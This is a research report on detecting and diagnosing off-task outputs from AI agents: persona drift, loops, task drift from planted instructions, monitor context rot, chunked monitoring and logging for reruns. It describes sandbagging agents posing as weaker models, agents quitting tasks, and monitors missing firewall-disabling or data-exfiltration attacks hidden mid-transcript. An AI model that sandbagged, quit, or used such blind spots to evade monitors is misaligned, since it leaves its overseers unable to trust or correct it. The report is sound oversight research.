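3. Another model judged which answers fully played the role.
4. The researchers averaged the activations over the words of those answers to get one vector per role.
5. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the average for the default character. The result is the Assistant Axis.

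A reply's position on this axis is the dot product of its activations with the axis. A high value means the model is close to its default character. Lu and colleagues also searched for the main way the roles differ, and found a similar direction in all three models.

They then had other models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. Conversations about coding and writing kept the models in the assistant's range, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them well away from it. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept a model near its default. Emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its own experience moved it away.

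The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. This is evidence against a mood that builds up by itself, although the latest message also depends on the conversation so far. In one conversation, a prompt that made Qwen play a broker of insider information pushed it far from the assistant's range. It moved back after a series of practical questions, and then refused half the time when asked how to get a fake passport.

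Lu and colleagues used steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it writes, to show that the axis affects behaviour. Without steering, Qwen answered a question about its name correctly even when prompted to be a debugger. When steered away from the assistant, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

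They also tested a gentler intervention, activation capping, which acts only when a reply falls below a chosen position on the axis:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation vector, v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2 units along the axis. If the position is 7, it changes nothing. Lu and colleagues applied the formula to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They report that capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used role-play to obtain such answers, without lowering scores on four standard benchmarks. *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives figures that imply a cut of about half, from 83% to 41% for Qwen and from 65% to 33% for Llama.

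These results make it plausible that some odd messages come from a change of persona. They don't show that this is the most likely explanation when an agent says goodbye while repairing a payroll program, since coding kept the models close to their default persona. A model's position on the axis also doesn't identify which character has replaced the assistant. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues did not test reasoning models, frontier models or conversations nearly as long as an agent's session.

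### Probes for new tasks and for loops

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, also used activations to detect when outside text gives a model a new task. They recorded the activations at the last token of the user's request and again after the model had read a document, then trained a probe on the difference. Half of their test documents contained a planted instruction.

The probe's AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen document with a planted instruction a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best probes reached at least 0.99 on all six models. On a harder private collection with longer documents, more languages and subtler instructions, the probe for one model scored 0.934, and 0.989 after retraining.

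The "task drift" that Abdelnabi and colleagues detect involves instructions from outside the user's request. Following such an instruction does not count as an abrupt off-task output in this report. The signal was about as strong when the model ignored the instruction as when it followed it, so the probe detects that the network has registered an instruction, not that the model is about to leave its task. An evaluator could use the probe to check whether a hidden request prompted an odd message, but it might not detect anything before a spontaneous farewell.

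Repetition can also be detected from the activations. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) split the reasoning of three small DeepSeek models into chunks at each blank line. They labelled a chunk "word salad" if it was nearly identical in meaning to an earlier one, then trained a probe to recognise such chunks from the activations at the blank line that followed. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe was right 78% to 94% of the time, depending on the problems and the temperature.

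When the probe flags two long chunks in a row, or five short ones, the software cuts off the text and adds a sentence about focusing on the core problem. At temperature 0, this shortened the smallest model's answers to a set of graduate-level science questions from an average of 23,449 tokens to 10,004, and accuracy fell by one percentage point. Some answers started looping again after the cut.

"Self-aware", the term Xie and colleagues use for models in these loops, is too strong. A network that predicts repeated text has to process the earlier copies, so it is unsurprising that its activations differ from those for new text. This difference did not get the models out of the loops either. When Qwen-7B started looping on school mathematics problems at temperature 0, 98% of the chunks that followed were also repeats.

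### A minimal model of a sudden shift

A model's output can change suddenly without a sudden change in its input. In *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts*, Johnson and Huo (2026) propose a mechanism by which a response can begin well and then turn bad, though they call their picture extremely simplified. Their preprint *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) gives the mathematics.

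The model replaces whole phrases with symbols, with A standing for the prompt, B for good content and D for bad content. Each symbol has one fixed vector. A single attention head averages the vectors of all the symbols so far, giving more weight to those that align with the latest one. The next symbol is whichever of B and D has the larger dot product with that average, with no randomness in the choice.

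Suppose the prompt favours good content, but good content points slightly more towards bad content than towards itself. Each good phrase then adds a little weight to the bad side. The number of good phrases before the shift is

n* = Σ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) exp(Pᵢ·B / T) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B / T)]

rounded up to a whole number. The sum covers each earlier piece of the conversation, Pᵢ, and T is a constant that reflects how the network scales attention.

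In an invented case with only a prompt, A·B is 0.5, A·D is 0.2, B·B is 0.6, B·D is 0.7 and T is 1. The prompt contributes 0.49 to the good side, and each good phrase contributes 0.18 to the bad side. After two good phrases, the good side is still larger, at 0.49 to 0.36. After three, it is smaller, at 0.49 to 0.55, so the fourth phrase is bad. A reader would see an abrupt change, although the balance had been moving steadily since the first phrase. If B·D were smaller than B·B, good content would reinforce itself and the shift would never happen.

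Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six models with 124 to 410 million parameters and three prompts, including "Is the Earth flat?". It correctly predicted whether the bad content would come immediately or later in 16 of 18 cases, compared with 13 for always guessing "immediately". The 94% accuracy in the published article excludes two borderline cases. The method also has trouble with negation, because "The Earth is not flat" has nearly the same words as "The Earth is flat".

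*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (May 2026) extends this work and includes an analysis of 207,443 chatbot messages from conversations with 19 people who had suffered harm. The best predictor of whether the next message would be undesirable was the share of earlier content that was undesirable, with an odds ratio of 4.7. Conversation length made almost no difference. This fits the evidence on context contamination, though it comes from a small and unusual group of users. A follow-up, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (July 2026), extends the theory to more layers but, for simplicity, keeps one attention head per layer and ignores word order.

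The theory is useful mainly because it shows how a gradual process can produce a visible jump. It is much less useful for predicting an off-task output, because Johnson and Huo have to specify the competing kinds of content in advance. An evaluator can't do that for everything a model might produce, such as a farewell or a soup recipe. Most of the bad answers in Johnson and Huo's work are also still about the subject of the question.

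### Do internal signs come first?

An internal signal would be most valuable if it appeared before the model left its task. The studies differ on this.

| Study | Signal | When it appears | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Position on the Assistant Axis | One turn before a harmful answer | Correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | Change in activations after reading a document | Before the reply begins | AUC of 0.99 or more, but for planted instructions |
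| Xie and colleagues | Activations at blank lines | After the repetition has begun | 78% to 94% of chunks for one model |
| Johnson and Huo | Dot products between prompt, good and bad content | Before the bad content | Right in 16 of 18 cases |

The Assistant Axis result gives one turn of warning, but Lu and colleagues had told the model to play a role in that turn, so a reader could have seen the risk without looking at activations. In the Word Salad Chopper example, the probe gave a score near zero at chunk 209 to a sentence about a sum that didn't come out right, and a close variant at chunk 255 still scored below 0.0001. The score had reached 1 by chunk 430, after many more repeats, so the probe detects established loops rather than predicting them. Duan and colleagues' work on circular reasoning is more encouraging, because they saw internal activity change before the wording began to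 repeat exactly.

Gradual drift may not provide a warning either. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues) measured how far the word predictions of three open models diverged from those of GPT-4.1 as conversations went on. The gap settled around a stable level. Reminders of the goal lowered that level, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. The conversations were short, and the study measured output probabilities rather than activations, so a slow build-up over thousands of messages remains possible.

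None of these figures is a false-alarm rate for spontaneous shifts, and that rate matters a lot when shifts are rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 begins an off-task episode, and a monitor catches every episode but also flags 1% of normal messages. In 100 sessions of 2,000 messages each, it would catch about 20 episodes and raise about 2,000 false alarms. Measuring the actual false-alarm rate would require activations from many complete sessions, including ones where nothing went wrong.

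### When a model writes that it needs a break

During Chroma's copying test, Qwen3-8B wrote about taking a break. There are at least four ways to interpret an off-task output like this, though its content can make boredom seem like the obvious explanation.

People writing about long, dull tasks often complain and mention plans to do something nicer, so the model may have been imitating them when it continued a dull text with a complaint. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, given an equally dull text, produced something like the web address of an old news story. If tedium determines the content, complaints should be common among the unrelated outputs, and they should become rarer when the task is just as repetitive but the prompt doesn't present it as work. Chroma's examples are too few to test either prediction.

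The sentence may also be an arbitrary continuation, meaning that a small change in the prompt would have led to a different subject. Chroma used a temperature of 0, so random sampling can't explain it. Yona and colleagues' explanation of repeated words supports this reading, because it implies that the instruction had little influence by then. The repeated word was "golden", which may have led to sunshine and then to the beach, though that is a guess. Arbitrariness would be a poor explanation if the same complaint kept appearing with unrelated words such as "orange" or "run".

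A change of persona would explain why the complaint is written from a human perspective. Lu and colleagues' steered models invented birthplaces and careers, and a model that writes as a person can easily write as a tired person. But copying a text is a very bounded task, and bounded tasks kept their models close to the assistant persona. This explanation overlaps with imitation, since models learn their characters from human writing, but it predicts a broader change. A model that has taken on a human persona should also answer as a human if asked who it is. Its position on the axis should drop before or during the complaint, and capping should make the complaint less likely. Researchers could test these predictions because Qwen3-8B is an open model.

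Finally, the sentence could report something the model felt. People can take model welfare seriously without believing this about any particular output. Long, Sebo and colleagues argued in 2024 that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious in the near future, so developers should start assessing their systems for consciousness. On this view, learning the words from people doesn't rule out a feeling, because children learn the word "tired" from people too. Finding a mechanism doesn't rule one out either, since human tiredness also has a mechanism. Lu and colleagues cite research in which models could describe patterns that experimenters had inserted into their activations, and could predict their own answers better than other models could. Some of what models say about themselves may therefore depend on what is happening inside them.

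The case against treating this sentence as a self-report is much stronger. A self-report has to be caused, at least in part, by the condition it describes. When experimenters insert a pattern, they know the correct description and can check whether the model's answer changes with the pattern. But there is no independent measure of tiredness in Qwen3-8B, and nobody had asked the model how it was. A model trained on human writing could produce the sentence whether or not it felt anything, and it could not take the trip to the beach. Perez and Long think self-reports could eventually help settle questions of moral status, but they wrote in 2023 that self-reports from the models available then were unreliable, often because they reflected what a human would say. They proposed training models on questions about themselves that have checkable answers, then asking them questions whose answers can't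 be checked.

Reruns and activation measurements can distinguish between imitation, arbitrary continuation and a change of persona, at least in open models. They can't rule out a feeling that accompanies any of these, because the feeling would not have to change the words. Tests that have the model choose between options could provide some evidence about its preferences. If a model gave up points to avoid dull tasks across many settings and wordings, that would be a better reason for concern than a single remark about a break or a single attempt to quit, like that of the AI radio host DJ Claude.

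## How can off-task outputs be detected?

The most practical way to find off-task outputs is to run low-compute checks on every message, then have a model or a person read the flagged passages. Researchers built most available detectors for related problems, such as loops, failed runs and dangerous actions, so their published accuracy is a poor guide to how well they would catch a farewell or a soup recipe. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, separates detectors that look for explicit signals, such as repeated actions, from those that interpret what an agent did in light of its task. Explicit signals take little compute to check, but some off-task messages look normal on all of them. The methods below need only the transcript, unlike probes of a model's activations.

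### Repeated text

The simplest check counts repeated word sequences, but a fixed threshold can miss shorter loops. Pipis and colleagues' threshold of 20 copies, for example, misses a loop that ends after 15. Lee and colleagues' more flexible method finds the most frequent sequence of each length from 4 to 16 tokens. It takes the most common distance between occurrences as the length of the repeated passage, then measures how much of the remaining text that passage covers. Coverage is low for a sentence that recurs five times in a long report and nearly complete for a phrase that the model repeats until it reaches its output limit.

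Evaluators can use compression to measure repetition without choosing a sequence length. Programs such as gzip replace a repeated passage with a short pointer to its earlier copy, and *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that repeated sequences determine how well such compression works. The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size. A few pages of English prose shrink to roughly 50% of their size, while 50 copies of a 60-character sentence shrink to about 3%. To detect loops for LoopGuard, Xu and colleagues combine this ratio with the type-token ratio, the number of different tokens divided by the total number. The type-token ratio falls as text gets longer, even in normal text, because common words recur, so evaluators should compare passages of equal length.

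An evaluator also has to decide how much text to compress at once. If an agent says goodbye in ten messages, each farewell may look ordinary, and the repetition shows up only when the software compresses the messages together. Gzip looks back only about 32,000 characters, so it misses phrases that recur at longer intervals. These checks work better on the agent's commentary than on the files it writes, because tables, configuration files and test data are repetitive even when the agent is on task.

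Repeated actions can be flagged in the same way. *DeLoop* (2026) uses exact repeats to train agents to avoid loops, and mentions that OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, uses a similar rule to flag an agent as "stuck". Khanal and colleagues ended a run if the agent called the same tool with the same arguments three times within six steps. Such rules miss near-repeats, such as a search with one changed word, and can interrupt sensible repetition, such as checking on a download.

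An exact-repeat rule also misses new actions unrelated to the task. *STAPO* (2026) describes a failed run in a text-based household simulation, where a small Qwen model had to look at a CD under a desk lamp. The agent picked up a CD and, at step 23, went to the bed. At step 35 it looked at another CD for the second time in a row, although nothing had changed. A repeat rule with a low enough threshold could catch step 35, but it would miss the trip to the bed.

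### Distance in meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. An evaluator can compare each message with the task instruction, the agent's previous message, or both. The table gives invented values for the payroll session described at the start of this report.

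| Message | Content | Similarity to the task | Similarity to the agent's previous message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | Reads logs | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 242 | Says goodbye | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 244 | Says goodbye again | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| 246 | Gives a soup recipe | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 248 | Reads logs | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Comparing neighbouring messages reveals the abrupt shift at message 242 but misses the second farewell, and it also flags the return to work at message 248. Comparing each message with the task identifies the whole episode. Very high similarity between neighbouring messages can also reveal a loop, even if the wording changes. This could give an earlier warning than counting words, since Duan and colleagues found that loops repeat in meaning before they repeat word for word.

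Distance from the task is a weak signal when an off-task message uses the task's vocabulary. The vending agent's report to the FBI was about vending machine fees, so it might have scored as fairly relevant. But an agent that must install a missing font before printing payslips may write several on-task messages that seem unrelated to payroll. Many embedding models also give unrelated texts a similarity well above 0, so an evaluator should base the threshold on normal messages from the same kind of task.

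### Tool calls, length and keywords

Models usually say goodbye without making a tool call, so an evaluator can count consecutive messages without one. This takes a few lines of code because scaffolds already log tool calls. The check would have caught o3-mini's roughly 1,300 messages without a valid call in Vending-Bench, but not the agents that suddenly counted files in a system folder, because they used valid calls.

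Message length helps detect some of the other forms. An empty reply, or one that reaches the output limit, is worth checking. The length of a whole run is less useful, because a long run may still be on task. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) cites research in which coding agents' failed runs were consistently longer and more variable than their successful ones, but in 72% to 81% of the failures, the agent had already found the file it needed to change.

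Among methods that require few resources, keyword search is the most precise for finding phrases an evaluator already knows, such as "thank you for your participation". The UK AI Security Institute has used searches like this on its own transcripts. They miss anything nobody thought to look for, including the same farewell in Korean. They also flag an agent that writes "goodbye" in an email the task asked for, so it helps to search commentary separately from tool arguments. Once a reader finds a new kind of odd message, searching for its distinctive words can show whether it occurs in other sessions.

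### The Meltdown Onset Point

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal and colleagues propose a detector that uses only the names of the tools an agent calls. Its Meltdown Onset Point is the step at which the agent's recent calls become disorganised. At each step t, the software takes the last five calls and computes their entropy, the measure that Luo and colleagues applied to tokens:

H(t) = −Σ pᵢ × log(pᵢ)

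Here pᵢ is the share of the five calls that used tool i. The onset is the first step that meets two conditions:

H(t) > θ and H(t) − H(t − 5) > δ

The first threshold, θ, sets how varied the calls must be. The second, δ, sets how much more varied they must be than the calls five steps earlier, which should separate a sudden change from steady exploration.

Suppose the last five calls are read, write, search, read and email. "Read" has a share of 2/5 and each of the others 1/5. With natural logarithms, which give entropy in units called nats,

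H = −(0.4 × ln 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 1.33 nats

Base-2 logarithms give the same quantity as 1.92 bits. Five identical calls have an entropy of 0 in either unit.

Khanal and colleagues set θ at 1.711 bits and δ at 0. Five calls can produce only a few entropy values, so it is easy to work out what these thresholds mean in practice.

| Different tools in five calls | Possible entropy in bits | Above 1.711? |
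|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 0.72 or 0.97 | No |
| 3 | 1.37 or 1.52 | No |
| 4 | 1.92 | Yes |
| 5 | 2.32 | Yes |

The rule therefore flags an agent when its last five calls used at least four different tools and were more varied than the calls before them. Because δ is 0, any increase in variety is enough. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and reads the file again has used four tools in a sensible order, but the rule could still flag it as melting down.

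Conversely, the rule misses much of what Khanal and colleagues call a meltdown. Their description includes repeating the same tool calls, which lowers entropy instead of raising it. A farewell contains no tool call, so it doesn't enter the calculation.

The detector also has no measured accuracy. Khanal and colleagues describe a plan to label 50 runs by hand and choose the thresholds that best match the labels. They instead used thresholds from 1,590 runs on short tasks, and their table for precision and recall is blank.

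### Do the strongest models melt down most?

Khanal and colleagues applied the rule in a study of 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. The tasks would take a person between five minutes and over two hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, giving 23,392 completed runs. The highest meltdown rate was 19%, for DeepSeek V3 on the longest tasks. The two models with the highest rates also completed the most work on these tasks, so Khanal and colleagues conclude that the strongest models melt down most, which they call the "MOP paradox".

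A simpler explanation is that these models use more varied tools and the detector flags that variety. The table compares flagged runs with failed ones for six of the ten models, using the simpler of the two scaffolds. Medium tasks would take a person 5 to 30 minutes.

| Model | Medium tasks: flagged | Medium tasks: failed | Longest tasks: flagged | Longest tasks: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 10% | 7% | 19% | 20% |
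| MiniMax M2.5 | 7% | 6% | 13% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 4% | 4% | 20% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 4% | 10% | 0% | 33% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 53% | 0% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 91% | 0% | 92% |

On medium tasks, the rule flagged more DeepSeek V3 runs than failed, so at least about a quarter of the flagged runs must have succeeded. An agent can melt down and recover, but the more obvious explanation is that the rule flagged varied, competent work. Kimi K2.5's results are also hard to reconcile with the paradox, because it failed as often as DeepSeek V3 on the longest tasks but the rule flagged it about a fifth as often.

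Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models attempt ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral, for example by "calling the same tool repeatedly with minor argument variants". But the formula doesn't include arguments, so repeated calls to the same tool would lower the entropy. The zeros for weaker models also don't show that those models stayed coherent, because the detector couldn't register loops and the scaffold ended any run with three identical calls in six steps.

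The rule also has more chances to trigger on longer tasks. Comparing two full windows takes at least ten calls, while a typical successful run on a short software task has four to six steps. This could explain some of the increase on the longest tasks, though DeepSeek V3's rate fell to 5% on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes before rising to 19%.

The finding that failed coding runs are more variable gives the paradox some support, but it concerns variation among runs, not variety within five calls. People could settle the question by reading a sample of flagged and unflagged runs, without knowing which are which, and labeling the meltdowns. Until then, the 19% is best read as the share of runs with a burst of varied tool use.

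When an output is flagged, Khanal and colleagues recommend saving the agent's progress and restarting it with a fresh context rather than abandoning the run. A restart would change the behaviour an evaluator is testing, so the flag is more useful for showing evaluators which part of the transcript to read. A second rule that flags unusually low entropy would help detect loops, but it would also flag an agent that has to read 20 files in a row.

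### A second model as reader

A model that reads the transcript can detect a farewell in any language or an invented crisis. But such models have the same difficulty with long inputs as the agents they check. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, 2026) measured this by having Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro check coding agents' transcripts for dangerous actions. The models received instructions similar to those Anthropic uses for automated monitoring, adjusted for each model so that it wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts.

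In one test, models had to spot an agent maliciously disabling a firewall. They missed it 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless work came before the transcript as when they saw the original transcript alone. In another test, Martin and Roger added an obvious attack to a single command in a real session, such as sending the user's data to an outside address. All three models missed more of these attacks in long transcripts, especially when the attack was in the middle. When the firewall transcript had 500,000 tokens before it and 100,000 after it, detection fell to 5% for a model without extended reasoning. Detection fell much less for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning.

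Martin and Roger also tried several remedies:

- **More reasoning** usually helped, though GPT-5.4 gained nothing from it in the firewall test with text added in front.
- **Repeated checks** during the session helped, because the monitor could read an action while it was still near the end of its input.
- **Reminders** after every tool call helped with obvious attacks, but not with the firewall transcripts when there were 300,000 tokens on both sides.
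- **Fine-tuning** GPT-4.1 on transcripts with planted attacks greatly improved its results on very similar attacks, but made no statistically significant difference in the firewall test. Training on artificial business logs made the firewall results worse.

A soup recipe in a programming session is probably more like the obvious attacks than the subtle ones, so reminders and repeated checks may well help detect it. Newer models may also lose less accuracy than these did. Long inputs can cause false alarms as well as misses. In *Paranoid Monitors*, monitors rated harmless runs as more suspicious than malicious ones once the context exceeded 30,000 tokens. However, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that accuracy fell with length on only some datasets.

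Splitting the transcript avoids much of the problem. *Using chunked monitoring to detect deception* describes a small experiment with 553 transcripts from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. GPT-4.1 mini looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, either in the whole transcript or in pieces of 20 messages. Each split transcript received the highest score of any of its pieces. For agents that pretended to be a weaker model, splitting caught about 86% of the cases that GPT-4.1 mini had missed in the whole transcripts. Splitting produced no false alarms.

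Neither method found any of the 17 cases in which an agent gave up when it could have continued, which were the cases most like a farewell or resignation. The model scored them near 0, which indicates high confidence that nothing was wrong. This may be because its instructions were about sandbagging, and an agent that simply quits may not look deceptive.

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested whether nine models could notice when a chatbot had given a user somebody else's data, and found that precise instructions helped a lot. In the easiest cases, the chatbot gave the wrong kind of value, such as a blood type instead of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught all of these, while the models averaged 58.9% (guessing would give 50%). When the instructions told the models to check whether the value was of the right kind, they averaged 83.8%.

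Detection also depends on the categories on the scoring form. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated check on conversations with an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. In one batch, the check caught only 2 of the 9 recurring problems that human reviewers confirmed. The model behind the check had detected many faults, but its form had no place for them because it covered only the customer's intent, brand voice and personalization. In a later set of 220 conversations, the model wrote 114 notes about mishandled confirmations or shopping carts and filed 113 of them under brand voice. None of these scores could make a conversation fail, because the final check looked only for crashes and a few fixed errors. A form that offers only "correct", "incorrect" and "refused" would similarly hide an off-task output such as a soup recipe.

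An evaluator should also find out how much of the transcript the judge model receives. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), the software cut the middle out of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters, or around 3,400 tokens, and kept only the first 600 characters of each tool result. The judge would have missed any off-task output in the removed text, such as an agent repeatedly saying goodbye.

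### Why most flags are wrong

Rare events cause the same problem for transcript checks as for probes of activations: false alarms outnumber correct flags. Suppose 1% of messages are off-task, and a detector flags 95% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of normal messages (its specificity). In 10,000 messages, it flags 95 of the 100 off-task ones and 495 of the 9,900 normal ones. Only 95 of the 590 flags, or 16%, are right. In general, if p is the share of messages that are off-task,

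share of flags that are right = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

If only 1 message in 1,000 is off-task, the share of flagged messages that are actually off-task falls to about 2%. In the original example, catching every off-task message would raise this share only from 16% to 17%, while raising specificity from 95% to 99% would raise it to 49%.

Many monitors perform worse than the 95% figures suggest. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), models that looked for misbehaviour missed from under 10% to about 70% of it, and those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms.

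Counting flags is therefore a bad way to estimate how common off-task messages are. In the example, the detector flags 5.9% of messages when the true rate is 1%. Zhang and colleagues discuss a standard correction from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.059 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90, which is 1%, as it should be. The estimate is very sensitive to specificity, though. If an evaluator assumed a specificity of 94.5% instead of 95%, it would drop to 0.45%. The correction also fails when a detector flags nothing, as happened with the check on the coffee agent.

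### A cheap filter, then close reading

Having a careful reader check the messages a filter flags solves much of this problem. Suppose the reader examines only the 590 flagged messages, recognises 90% of the off-task ones and wrongly confirms 2% of the normal ones. It would confirm about 86 off-task messages and 10 normal ones, so 90% of its findings would be right. Without the filter, the same reader would have to judge all 10,000 messages, 17 times as many, and only 31% of its findings would be right. However, the two stages together find only 86 of the 100 off-task messages, compared with 95 for the filter alone.

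This calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. But both could misclassify an honest report that a task is impossible, because it contains no tool call and sounds like a resignation.

Developers already use two-stage screening to block harmful content. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind independently developed systems in which lightweight probes screen all traffic and a model that needs more compute examines only the flagged cases. The same approach could detect off-task outputs.

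1. Separate the agent's commentary from its tool arguments and tool results.
2. Run the cheap checks on every message: exact repeats, compression over the last 20 messages, similarity to the task, messages in a row without a tool call, and known phrases.
3. Merge flags that are close together, so that 50 farewells in a row count as one possible episode.
4. Give a model the task instruction, the flagged passage and about ten messages on either side. Ask whether the passage serves the task, whether the change was sudden and whether anything in the input asked for it.
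5. Have a person read every episode that the model confirms and some that it rejects.

The five checks in step 2 need strict thresholds because their false alarms add up. If each wrongly flagged 5% of normal messages, independently of the others, together they would flag 23%. At 1% each, they would flag about 5%.

Someone who reads only flagged messages never sees what the filter misses, so an evaluator also has to test the filter. Checking a random sample of unflagged messages takes a lot of reading. If 300 of them contain nothing off-task, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 94 missed messages among about 9,400 unflagged ones, which is as many as the filter caught. Planting known examples, as Martin and Roger did with attacks, takes much less reading. An evaluator could copy 100 farewells, invented crises and unrelated passages from other transcripts into normal sessions at random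 points, and count how many the filter flags. This measures sensitivity only for the forms planted, so reading a few complete sessions is still worthwhile.

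## How can an evaluator find the cause of one?

An evaluator can test possible causes of an off-task output by rerunning the model from just before it with one thing changed, preferably many times. This works only if the log contains exactly what the model received. Current evaluation software can save nearly everything these tests require, but it doesn't save some of the most useful records by default.

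### What to record

Nobody knows in advance which message will turn out to be strange, so the log should contain the following for every message:

- the raw output, including special tokens such as the one that marks the end of a turn
- the stop reason, which distinguishes a message that the model finished from one that ran into the output limit
- the exact input, including every message that the scaffold inserted
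- the message's position in the session, the number of tokens in the context window and the number of messages since the last compaction
- the temperature and other sampling settings
- the versions of the model and scaffold, and whatever the provider reveals about the server

The evaluator also needs regular snapshots of the test environment, so that an agent can restart partway through a session with the same files. Providers of hosted models usually return a finished message instead of its tokens, so evaluators may be able to see special tokens only for models they run themselves.

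Inspect stores much of the information an evaluator needs to find the cause. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.event* page, the entry for each model call includes the messages the model received, the generation settings, the output and the number of retries. It also shows whether the reply came from a cache. Evaluators should turn caching off before rerunning a message, or they may get the same stored reply each time.

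However, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* page, Inspect normally saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. To keep the raw exchange behind a farewell at message 900, an evaluator therefore has to turn on --log-model-api before the run. This can take a lot of storage, since 2,000 requests of 30,000 tokens each add up to about 210 million characters before compression. Even without the setting, Inspect logs the provider's identifiers for most requests, which an evaluator can use to ask the provider about a particular call.

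Software versions matter because the log can be wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) shows that, until a fix in late October 2026, the logged input for a call could change if the agent later edited a message. Other fixes that month addressed a duplicated task prompt after some compactions, a hint that made Gemini models loop on tool calls, and a fault that made Gemini 2.5 Pro repeat calls after a tool result. An evaluator who saw one of those loops in an older log could easily have blamed the model. The model that served a request can also differ from the one the evaluator chose, for instance when a routing service forwards the request.

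Inspect Scout and Docent, two popular tools for reading transcripts, carry over different parts of an Inspect log. Scout keeps the messages, generation options and full list of events, according to Meridian Labs' *Transcripts* page. It has no field for the distance from the last compaction, but evaluators can work this out from its timelines, which include compactions according to Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* page. Transluce describes a Docent import that converts messages, scores and metadata but doesn't mention individual model calls, so evaluators who use Docent should keep the original logs.

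### Snapshots

Snapshots take the most planning. Inspect can save an agent's state, its event history and chosen files on the test computer, but not running programs or effects elsewhere, such as an email the agent has sent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Checkpointing* page gives a default interval of 500,000 tokens once an evaluator turns the feature on. If each call uses 30,000 tokens, Inspect takes a snapshot about every 17 calls. Evaluators can choose a shorter interval, down to a single turn.

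By default, Inspect deletes the snapshots when an evaluation completes successfully, and it may well do so even if the model produced a stray farewell. The feature is meant for crash recovery, so it restores the latest snapshot of an unfinished run. Starting 20 copies from an earlier snapshot would probably require extra code.

Hawk, METR's system for running evaluations, also leaves snapshots off by default. METR's *Checkpointing & resume* page warns that most current agents don't support snapshots, and that with those agents they fail silently. Even with a suitable agent, Hawk saves no files from the test computer unless the evaluator or the task lists them. METR therefore recommends checking that snapshots work on a short run before relying on them for a test that lasts days.

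### What each cause predicts

*Model Forensics*, a June 2026 paper, proposes forming hypotheses about why a model behaved as it did and then testing them. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, mentions two of its techniques. Researchers can regenerate phrases in the model's written reasoning (resampling), or write the beginning of the reasoning and have the model continue it (prefilling). Many providers of hosted models do not allow this access to the reasoning, but evaluators can run similar tests on the visible history.

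The table shows how often an off-task output should recur in each test, assuming that it had only one cause.

| Test | Unlucky draw | Passage in the history | Input length | Tendency of this model | Server fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the same input again | Rarely | Often | Often | Often | Often, but only on affected servers |
| Ask for the same step in a fresh context | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Often, if the step itself triggers it | Often, but only on affected servers |
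| Delete or replace the suspect passage | Rarely | Rarely | Often | Often | Often, but only on affected servers |
| Shorten the history but keep the passage | Rarely | Often | Rarely | Often | Often, but only on affected servers |
| Run the same model on other servers | Rarely | Often | Often | Often | Rarely |
| Run another model on the same input | Rarely | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Rarely | Depends on the servers |

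A formatting fault in the scaffold has no column because it affects the input itself. The off-task output should recur when the evaluator resends the recorded request, and stop when the evaluator rebuilds the request with correct formatting.

### Sending the same input again

Resampling the odd message is the best first test. The evaluator sends the model exactly the same input, with the same settings, and counts how many of the new replies are off-task. This requires no snapshot because the model's next message depends only on its input. The evaluator needs a snapshot when the agent has to continue and use its tools.

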